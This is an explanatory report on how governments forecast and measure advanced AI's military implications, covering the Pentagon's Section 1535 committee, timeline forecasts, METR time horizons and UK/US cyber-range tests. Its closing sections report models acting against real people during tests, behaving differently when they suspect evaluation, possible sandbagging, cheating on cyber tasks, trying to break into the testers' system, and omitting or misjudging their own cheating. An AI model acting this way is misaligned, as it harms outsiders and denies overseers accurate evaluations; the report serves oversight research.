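# How governments assess the military implications of advanced AI and decide what security to fund

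## What governments are trying to find out, and who does the work

Defence ministries, intelligence agencies and their advisers assess the military implications of advanced AI by estimating what future systems will be able to do, which countries will have them, and how they would change war and espionage. Officials need these estimates because they have to decide now whether to pay for protections such as hardened data centres and new encryption, though nobody yet knows how soon their countries will need them.

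Armed forces buy equipment to last for decades, while AI developers release new leading models many times a year. The U.S. House of Representatives' defence policy bill for 2027, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would authorise multiyear purchases of Arleigh Burke destroyers, a class that entered US service in 1991. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, point to the same mismatch in the previous year's defence law. Congress gave the Pentagon until June 2027 to agree on a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses, and until January 2028 to finish assessing the major ones. A model in service when the law passed in December 2025 could be two years old before anyone has assessed it. Procurement is also slow. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the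 Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists "the lagging pace of acquisitions and procurement of innovative technologies" among the weaknesses that military operations in 2026 exposed.

Planners describe the resulting problem in two terms. *Lead time* is the time from the decision to fund a capability or protection until it works. The *cost of delay* is the expected loss from starting later, set against what waiting saves. Suppose a protected data centre takes five years to build, and foreign spies will be able to break into an ordinary one in three years. A government that starts today will finish two years late. If it waits a year for better evidence, it will finish three years late, but it may learn in that year that it was about to build the wrong thing.

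*Advanced AI* is the general term for systems at least as capable as today's best models. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks, but definitions vary. IBM's definition, which the news site DefenseScoop quoted in *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, requires this for "any task". A forecaster who uses that definition will give a later date for AGI than one who requires only "most" tasks.

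### Section 1535 as an assessment order

The best documented order for such an assessment is Section 1535 of the US National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026. This annual act sets defence policy and permits programmes; the money comes in a separate law. Congress told the secretary of defense to form an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The full text is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI laws. (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War, and both names turn up in the documents.)

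The Pentagon's deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs co-chair the group. Its members include the second-ranking officers of the military services, the under secretaries for acquisition, research and intelligence, and the comptroller, who runs the department's budget. The comptroller's inclusion matters because an assessment made without a budget official can easily have no effect on what gets funded.

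Much of the committee's work is forecasting. It must analyse where AI models and their enabling technologies are heading over several future periods, and which of them could lead to AGI. Besides the language models of the day, Congress requires the committee to look at agentic algorithms (software that carries out tasks in many steps), neuromorphic computing (hardware patterned on the brain), cognitive science, new chip designs and the infrastructure that large-scale use would need. Congress seems to have made the list broad to avoid betting on one technical route. Infrastructure is the easiest item to check because analysts can count power stations and chip shipments.

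The committee must assess the technological, operational and doctrinal trajectories of America's rivals, including "any pursuit" of AGI. A country can train excellent models and still have forces that do not know how to use them, or write ambitious doctrine around systems it cannot build. Congress left open whether rivals are pursuing AGI at all, which is uncertain and a question for intelligence agencies.

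The committee must also work out how putting advanced or general-purpose AI into the Pentagon's networks would affect America's own forces, covering technology, doctrine, training and resources, and what that would mean for future commanders. It must analyse how adversaries could use advanced AI, and develop options and "counter-artificial intelligence strategies" to defend against it.

A further task, to write a strategy for adopting and overseeing the technology, ties the work to funding. The strategy must include guardrails that preserve human decision-making, ways for people to override the machine, and "broad resource requirements" for funding, personnel and infrastructure. It must also set measurable goals to support decisions on "resourcing, programming and budgeting". The goals will probably matter more than the resource estimate, because a budget office cannot do much with a broad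 requirement. If a goal is for a named set of networks to pass a named intrusion test by 2029, somebody can estimate the cost and somebody else can later check whether the goal was met.

Congress also asked for a policy on evaluating and adopting systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, but the wording leaves unclear what date "existing" refers to. The policy may cover models already in use if the date is December 2025, when the act became law. If it is instead whatever day the committee meets, the threshold rises with every release.

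The committee must meet at least once every three months and report to the congressional defence committees by January 31, 2027. The deputy secretary may add a classified annex to the report but must publish the rest. The committee's authority ends on December 31, 2027.

Section 1535 sets out the committee's duties as topics, but analysts need specific questions. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, suggested some about China in a letter of March 3, which his office reproduced in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). He wanted the committee to find out how well the United States can predict, before release, what leading Chinese systems will do. He also asked how large the gap is in model performance and in total training compute (the computing power used to make models), and what information would make the estimate more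 precise. Other questions were whether AI could become good enough at AI research to give one side an enduring lead, and whether power use, cooling or chip flows would reveal that China was training models in a secret data centre. These questions are more useful than the statute's wording because each has an answer that an analyst could get wrong. Banks added that the intelligence agencies would have to help with several of them, and that the committee should tell those agencies what it needs to know.

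### What changed from the Senate bill

Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota proposed an earlier version of the committee in the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604*, which he introduced on July 31, 2025. The formation date, reporting deadline, closing date and core membership were the same, but the subject was different. Rounds proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" and defined AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". Congress took AGI out of the committee's name and dropped the definition, although AGI still appears throughout the duties. Section 1535 defines "artificial intelligence" by reference to the defence authorization act for fiscal 2019, but does not define "AGI" or "advanced".

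This lets the committee study a dangerous hacking system without first arguing over whether it counts as AGI. But it also means that two offices can forecast "AGI" for the same report and mean different things by it.

Congress added the quarterly meetings, the policy on future systems, and the passages on human override and the effects on commanders. It removed a list of funding tools that Rounds had wanted the committee to consider: purchase commitments, financing arrangements, loans and loan guarantees. All of these can get a private company to start building before the government needs the finished product. The committee may still propose them, but Congress no longer asks it to, which looks like a loss for anything with a long lead time.

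The final text drew on Section 1626 of the Senate's defence bill and Section 235 of the House's, according to *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). ARI is an advocacy group that says it helped shape both, so its praise for the result is not independent.

### Whether the committee has met

As of June 30, 2026, Basumallik and colleagues knew of no public material showing whether the Pentagon had formed the committee on time or whether the committee had met. Congress did not require the department to announce either step, so the lack of an announcement does not prove that it missed the deadline. Unless officials disclose more beforehand, the report due in January will be the first solid evidence of any work by the committee.

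Even a committee formed on the last permitted day and meeting at the minimum pace would have met only three or four times before its report was due. Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, and its members already run large parts of the Pentagon. Basumallik and colleagues expect members to be tempted to hand the work to subordinates, who would draft something that satisfies Congress and put off the harder disagreements. They also note that the Pentagon has used such committees to spur action on software modernisation and autonomous systems, so this one could succeed too. The report should show whether the senior members took part. Forecasts without dates, a description of China's progress without an estimate of the gap, or goals that no one could fail to meet would each suggest that they did not.

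Some members of Congress wanted to go further in the fiscal 2027 act. The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina offered in June. It would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the Pentagon's chief AI officer, with duties that Section 1535 lacks:

- writing internal definitions for tiers of AGI, to guide intelligence collection and procurement;
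- running wargames on AI crises, and drafting response plans that cover AI developers and data centre operators;
- preparing strategies to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, from foreign states;
- weighing the case for a single, highly secure AGI project under the department's own control.

Harrigan's amendment would also require at least half of the technical staff to have graduate-level training or equivalent experience in AI or a related field, and the department to arrange postings of 90 days or more at leading AI laboratories. Its definition of AGI also differs from Rounds's. It covers systems that match or exceed human *experts* across many domains, including cyber offence, biological and nuclear applications, persuasion and self-improvement. A system could meet that definition while failing at many ordinary office tasks.

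Senators proposed more modest measures. A March list from With Honor (2026), an organisation that backs veterans in Congress, includes adding an assessment of progress towards AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on China and requiring the chief AI officer to address threats from AGI.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the fiscal 2027 act on December 8. Harrigan's section would have gone into Title II, on research and development, but that title has no section on AGI. It does include a pilot programme on data security for AI systems and a framework for assessing quantum computing programmes. Negotiators sometimes move provisions to another title, so AGI proposals could still appear elsewhere in the act.

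### Who does the work

Several Pentagon offices share responsibility. The chief digital and AI officer leads the team that must write the standard for assessing models. The under secretary for research and engineering follows the technology, with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency as the main sponsor of long-shot projects. The under secretary for intelligence and security follows rivals. Some of the steering committee's subject also falls under net assessment, the Pentagon's older practice of comparing two sides' strengths and trends over the long run.

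Evidence about other countries comes mostly from the intelligence agencies. Under Harrigan's amendment, a Pentagon analysis cell would get classified reporting on foreign AI programmes from the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the Central Intelligence Agency. The Energy Department's national laboratories, such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, have very large computers and decades of experience keeping weapon designs secret. Harrigan wanted to recruit from them, and to draw on the department's rules for nuclear secrets when deciding how to guard the most dangerous AI systems.

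Outside government, the research organisation RAND has a unit devoted to the subject. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* describes research on strategy and preparedness, and "hundreds" of "Day After" simulations for policymakers, company leaders and foreign partners. Because RAND starts this work itself and pays for it from its own income and philanthropic gifts, the centre can take up questions that no Pentagon office has asked, but no official has to act on the answers.

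Since October 2026 the White House has had its own body, the Super Intelligence Force, headed by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It is separate from the Pentagon's committee and, unlike that committee, has no basis in statute (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

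Britain's nearest equivalent is the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models for dangerous capabilities. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory does research for the armed forces. In NATO, most of the work is done by Allied Command Transformation in Norfolk, Virginia, which studies how the alliance's forces should change. China's closest counterpart is the Academy of Military Sciences, where the People's Liberation Army combines work on doctrine with research on military technology.

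### "Super intelligence" in American documents

"Super intelligence" in the Force's name means artificial intelligence, not machines that surpass people. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that replaced "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in federal usage. The order covers official communications, websites, reports and policy documents but does not change existing laws (*'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'*, Free Press Journal, 2026). The president's science adviser got 60 days to draft a legal definition (*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, Stanciuc, 2026).

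Elsewhere, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December. The Pentagon complied in November by renaming its chief AI office the "Super Intelligence Office" without changing its mission, according to *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (Military AI, 2026).

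The meaning of "superintelligence" therefore depends on who used the term and when. When Senator Banks asked in March 2026 how China thinks about "artificial superintelligence", he meant something beyond AGI. An executive-branch paper from November with "SI" in its title may be about ordinary AI, such as a chatbot that sorts invoices. Section 1535 keeps its original wording, so the steering committee could send Congress a report on "super intelligence" in January and use the term to mean only what the law calls artificial intelligence.

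## Estimating when the capabilities will arrive

The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. Their median for the full automation of labour, which also depends on businesses putting the machines to work, was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of the field, separates three dates that forecasters often treat as one: when a capability first exists, when people are using it widely, and when it measurably changes economies or relations between states. Planners worried about theft need the first date, because spies can steal a model before its developer releases it. To work out how a rival army will fight, they need to know when that army will be using the capability.

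### The methods and where they break

The simplest method is to measure something for several years, such as the computing power that developers use to train leading models, and extend the trend. That computing power has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. An analyst who extends the trend assumes that whatever drove the growth will continue, and cannot foresee a breakthrough or a plateau. A shortage of data could cause a plateau. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will use up the stock of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. A measure can also stop reflecting capability, for example when developers train their models to do well on a popular test.

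Expert surveys draw on the judgement of people who build the systems, but building AI and forecasting it are different skills. The 2047 median was 13 years earlier than the result of a similar survey only a year before, so neither figure was a sound basis for a budget. Researchers have also tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they were asked, although the evidence for this comes from a small set of predictions. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a handful of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them gave 81% and another quarter gave 30%. About a year later, in November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis. The proof was found with the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved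 math's most famous problem*.

Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets reward people for being right. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Metaculus users have a good record on short-term, well-defined questions, but nobody has a record on AGI because it has not happened. The organisers must define AGI narrowly to score the question, and a narrower definition is easier to meet, so their dates are probably earlier than those from surveys. Markets are also less suited to distant events because few people want to tie up money for a decade. In one tournament on existential risk, skilled forecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured debate.

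Some researchers build models of AI development instead. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra compared the computing power that developers would be able to afford with estimates of what the human brain uses, and got a median arrival date of about 2050. Analysts who put newer data into models of this kind get about 2030. In 2023 Tom Davidson added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Building these models requires writing down every assumption, and a modest change to one such as the brain's computing power can move the predicted date by decades. Estimates of that number differ by orders of magnitude. According to Sarma and colleagues, nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested Cotra's or Davidson's model.

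A scenario is a detailed story of how events could unfold, written to show officials what they would have to decide at each point. The best known is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, which runs from the models of that spring to AI that automates AI research. Scenarios do not require probabilities, so they are useful when nobody has reliable ones. But readers may mistake a vivid story for a likely one, even though each added detail makes the story less probable.

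Sarma and colleagues regard growth in computing power, the scale of investment and the general move towards earlier dates as robust signals, but any specific year as a weak one. They are reassured that different methods moved in the same direction. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because, as they also note, forecasters and AI companies share social circles and incentives. Survey respondents have probably also seen the same charts as people betting on markets.

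They advise planners to spend less time on predicting the exact year and to prepare for several futures, much as the Pentagon plans for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They recommend choosing in advance observable events that would trigger a review of the plan, such as AI completing multiweek software projects unaided or doing more than half of AI research. They also warn that annual assessments will be too slow if the biggest changes come in the late 2020s. If they are right, the one report that Congress ordered from the Pentagon's steering committee could be out of date within months, and the committee would do well to update its forecasts at each quarterly meeting.

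### METR's time-horizon trend

The trend planners are most likely to see comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's *time horizon* is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 20 update, found that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025, the doubling time was about seven months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours.

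METR explains the basic method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then makes six attempts at every task. Analysts fit a curve to the results, assuming that the odds of success fall steadily as tasks get longer:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log t

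Here p is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and the analysts estimate a and b from the model's results. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is the value of t at which b log t equals a.

A model with a 27-hour horizon can't necessarily work alone for 27 hours or replace an employee for three days. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the answers, while most jobs involve other people and unclear goals. METR's human times are also closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who already knows the project. At its horizon, a model has even odds of success on average, but its odds vary from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

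A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings above 27 hours. If the trend continues at 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach that level around September 2027. At the older rate of seven months per doubling, they would reach it around June 2028. For a working year of 2,000 hours, the dates would be autumn 2028 and summer 2030.

The doubling time therefore matters more than the exact horizon, and it is also more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that errors in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. At the current rate, that would move a forecast by about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger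 people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could mean that the true doubling time is different.

Long tasks are the weakest part of the data. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the lengths of the others. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added longer tasks, but their lengths are also estimates.

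Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always produce an equal step in difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. METR's assumption of equal steps holds up fairly well above 30 minutes, so the problem affects the history of the trend more than the part that planners now extend.

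In January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, used the trend to predict that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance of it being between 15 and 40. Within weeks a new model's horizon was measured at about 12 hours, up from five, and in March Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already seemed much too conservative. But the 12-hour measurement had a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, which was probably too wide to justify abandoning a two-month-old forecast. The 27 hours measured in November is close to the original forecast, although METR used a different set of tasks.

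A more serious limit is that METR can most easily score the kind of work at which AI is improving fastest. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which works best where a computer can check them. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that the speed-up might not be general. METR has also begun to test judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Much of the work in a military headquarters is closer to these tasks than to debugging software.

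### Why forecasters disagree

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on November 10 that they all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without it. Their main reason is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. If AI already speeds up AI research that much, better models should speed it up further.

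Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. METR would not be surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. Sarma and colleagues also suggest that AI may be doing more of the research only because the work is getting harder, in which case more automation would be needed just to maintain the current pace.

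The early dates have also shifted repeatedly. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. In August 2026 he gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November he was back at 2027. The definitions behind these dates varied somewhat, but a planner who followed the dates would have changed plans three times in less than two years.

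Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, expects full automation much later. He gave a median date of 2040 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released in November 2026. Forecasters who expect a slower path usually argue that AI cannot easily speed up every part of research. Even if software agents write all the code, researchers may still have to wait for chips, data and the results of large experiments, and new ideas may get harder to find. Some also doubt that present methods will ever produce AI that reasons reliably about unfamiliar problems. Others think the capabilities could come quickly but organisations will take decades to absorb them, as American factories did with electricity.

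Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, offers evidence for caution from inside the companies. An extrapolation from benchmark scores put the best time horizon on September 1, meaning the longest tasks at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, at 26.7 hours. The central estimate from OpenAI's records of real work was about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter, and the estimate from Google's records was about 9 minutes.

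These numbers probably overstate the gap. Staff may hand AI some tasks that nobody could complete, and if those made up more than a fifth of the total, no model could reach an 80% success rate. The gap is much smaller at lower success rates. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI reported that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours, well below 27 hours but far above 12 minutes. The share was 23% in March, so performance on real work is also improving quickly.

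The two camps' forecasts for the next few years differ less than their medians suggest. Erdil put about a 20% chance on an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. A planner who recorded only "2040" from that forecast would miss this probability, which matters most for anything needed this decade.

### How earlier military forecasts turned out

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory tested predictions about the year 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000. One was a government outlook, the US Army's Army After Next project, in which officers studied how wars would be fought in the 2020s. The others were a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Kott and Perconti discarded predictions that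 were too vague to judge or concerned only naval or air operations, leaving 81. One of these was that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many ground targets.

Ten senior Army scientists scored the predictions, each in the fields they knew. A prediction counted as correct if, by 2020, anyone in the world had built the system and proved it in tests, offered it for sale, or put it into use, even experimentally. The scientists could also give partial credit. The average score was 0.76. Predictions about information technologies, such as sensors, cyber warfare and command systems, averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti did not compare the sources, so there is no separate score for the Army's project.

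Other studies give very different results. Kott and Perconti cite work by Fye and colleagues from 2013, who counted a forecast as successful only if the event came close to the predicted year, which for a 20-year forecast meant within six years either way. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed this test, but only 14% of longer ones did. Much of the difference probably comes from the scoring, since Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as successful even if the technology arrived 15 years early. A ministry deciding when to start building needs to know the timing, and forecasters have a poor record of predicting it.

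A 2002 study by Richard Albright also found that forecasts about information technology did better than others. Of the forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000, about 80% were right in computing and communications, and fewer than half in other fields. Albright attributed this to computers already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, a trend forecasters could see and extend. The computing power behind AI has grown just as visibly, so the better record for information technology might seem encouraging for AI forecasts.

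But there are good reasons not to apply the 0.76 to AI. Kott and Perconti did not count technologies that nobody had predicted, which they consider a profound limitation. A planner in 1999 who believed only the correct predictions could still have missed the most important weapon of 2020. The scientists also made their judgements about two years before the target date, and they worked for an army that pays for long-range research and has an interest in making it look worthwhile. Most importantly, the predictions were mainly about particular devices, such as a laser-guided tank shell. It is easy to tell whether such a device works, but experts cannot agree on what would count as AGI. Unlike these devices, AI could also help to design its successors.

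Predictions about AI itself have a worse record. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, or from past predictions that had already failed.

### Turning disagreement into a probability

A planner who cannot settle a disagreement between forecasters can still combine their estimates. Suppose two teams estimate when a rival will have AI that can break into well-defended networks without human help. One team gives a 10% chance within one year and 50% within four. The other gives 0% and 10%. If the planner trusts both teams equally, averaging their estimates gives a 5% chance within one year and 30% within four.

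With a weight of w on the early team, the one-year probability is 10w percent and the four-year probability is 10 + 40w percent.

| Weight on the early team | Within one year | Within four years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 25% | 2.5% | 20% |
| 50% | 5% | 30% |
| 75% | 7.5% | 40% |
| 100% | 10% | 50% |

Moving ten points of weight from one team to the other changes the four-year figure by only four points, and no choice of weights can take it below 10% or above 50%. Whether a protection is worth buying even at 10% depends on its lead time and the consequences of delay. If it is, the planner can buy it without settling the weights.

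The averages only make sense if both teams are forecasting the same event. If the early team means a demonstration in a laboratory and the late team means regular use by an intelligence service, the 30% average is not the probability of either event. The weights should depend on how well each team has forecast short-range questions that are already settled, and on whether its evidence is independent. Five analysts who all rely on METR's chart should not count as five independent sources. The late team should also reconsider its 0%, which probably means "less than 1%", because no evidence could change a forecast of exactly zero.

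Waiting a year would do little to settle the disagreement, because even the early team gave a 90% chance that the capability would not arrive in that time. If it doesn't arrive, a planner who began with equal weights on the two teams should lower the early team's weight only from 50% to about 47%. The planner would then put the chance of it arriving in the following three years at about 26%.

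## Measuring what a country's own and rival systems can do now

Any forecast of when AI will be able to break into well-defended networks has to start from what AI can do today. A government can ask domestic companies for access to their models and run tests. It has less evidence about a rival's models, especially those the rival has not released.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, are government bodies that publish detailed results. By late 2025 AISI had studied more than 30 leading systems in fields including cyber attack, chemistry and biology, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Cyber attack is the easiest of these to test safely and score, because testers can check whether the model got into the machine. Campaign planning and intelligence analysis matter just as much to an army,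 but they are harder to score because success is less clear-cut, which is also why METR's time horizons mostly cover software.

### How a cyber test works

Testers first choose tasks whose difficulty they can describe in human terms. AISI has 96 short cyber tasks, such as working out what a program does without its source code. It used 70 of them in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) so that it could compare new models with old ones. Eighteen of the 70 suit a person with a technical background but little security experience, 25 call for one to three years in the field, 19 for three to ten years, and 8 for more than ten. Each model got five attempts at every task. Because the top level, expert, has only eight tasks, mastering one more raises a model's score at that level by 12.5 percentage points.

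To find out whether a model can carry out a whole attack, testers use a cyber range, a simulated network with weaknesses that an attacker can exploit one after another. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours, but like many of METR's figures for long tasks, this one does not come from timing people.

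In July 2026 the two institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights were due for release. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable US models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best US models did so in six and seven. The institutes also gave the models 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. On average, the best models turned 20 of these into attacks that let them run any code, while Kimi K3 did so with none.

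If a model succeeds once in ten attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. But an attacker may not need a high rate. If it were 10% and the attempts were independent, someone who attacked 20 similar networks would have an 88% chance of getting into at least one. By AISI's figures, a full-length run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, so 20 attempts would cost less than $2,000. A commander who needs a particular network to fail on a particular night needs a far more reliable model, so a score that alarms the people who defend networks can be of little use to those who plan operations.

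### From the test to a real network

The Last Ones is easier than most real targets. It has no defenders, models aren't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers left a route through the network for them to find. Models also start with some access to the network. UK AISI and CAISI therefore took Kimi K3's one success to show only that it can attack small, weakly defended systems if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

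AISI has since built harder cyber ranges with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which AISI published on December 1, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had reported the first model to complete The Last Ones, an earlier range, only in April. A planner who put off preparing because the spring tests were unrealistic would have had about eight months before a model passed a much more realistic one.

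AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these runs. That is the right setting for estimating what a spy could do with stolen weights, since a thief can usually remove the safeguards, but it would overstate what an ordinary customer can do with the public version.

A defence ministry could make its tests more realistic by running them on a copy of one of its own networks. It could then add one difficulty at a time, such as putting its own defenders on duty or taking away the model's initial foothold, and record how far the success rate falls at each step. A good result would show that the model works, but how much a force gains from it also depends on how fast the force adopts AI.

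Realism can also make tests dangerous. AISI used to give models internet access during some cyber tests because real attackers have it. In August 2026 it disclosed that models had used this access to act against real people outside their task. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most testing around the start of October with tighter internet controls and live monitoring. Even without such pauses, testers struggle to keep up. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) attributes this to the pace of new releases and the soaring cost of computing power.

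### Models that suspect a test

Models increasingly consider whether they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers this and other changes that make models harder to oversee. In 96% of runs of a pre-release alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 also reported this figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

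There is some evidence that models change their behaviour when they think they are being tested, though considering the possibility does not prove that a model did so. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice, a researcher who posts on the forum LessWrong, put Claude Fable 5.2 in an artificial setting that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the setting was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% without it and 53% with it). The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, so the exact numbers matter less than the contrast between the two versions. A government that saw the newer model behave well in a test would learn little about how it behaves on a military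 network.

Evaluators testing a model's abilities worry that it will deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' written reasoning, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug the software for their own evaluations, which would have given an untrustworthy model a chance to tamper with those evaluations.

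Models can also score too high by cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked tried to break the rules of cyber tasks at least some of the time, for example by searching the internet for the answer. In one test, which AISI had mistakenly made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing system.

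AISI's staff read the records of test runs by hand to check whether cheating has inflated the published scores. They cannot rely on asking the models, which labelled their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. The models' written reasoning is not enough either, because it often left out the cheating. AISI admits that its checks may work less well on more capable models.

A low score is harder to interpret than a high one that has survived this kind of review. A confirmed break-in proves that the model can break in, at least under those conditions. A failure may mean that the model lacks the skill, that it held back, or that the testers did not find the right way to use it. AISI thinks its July setup slightly understated the best that open-weight models could do, because the testers did not tune it for those models. A planner should treat the measured ability as a minimum and ask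 how hard the testers tried to get a higher score.

### What companies keep to themselves

Testers also depend on the access a company gives them. At a minimum, they get the public version of a model. With more access, they can use the model without safeguards, read its full reasoning, or examine internal records of how staff use it and how fast new models are improving.

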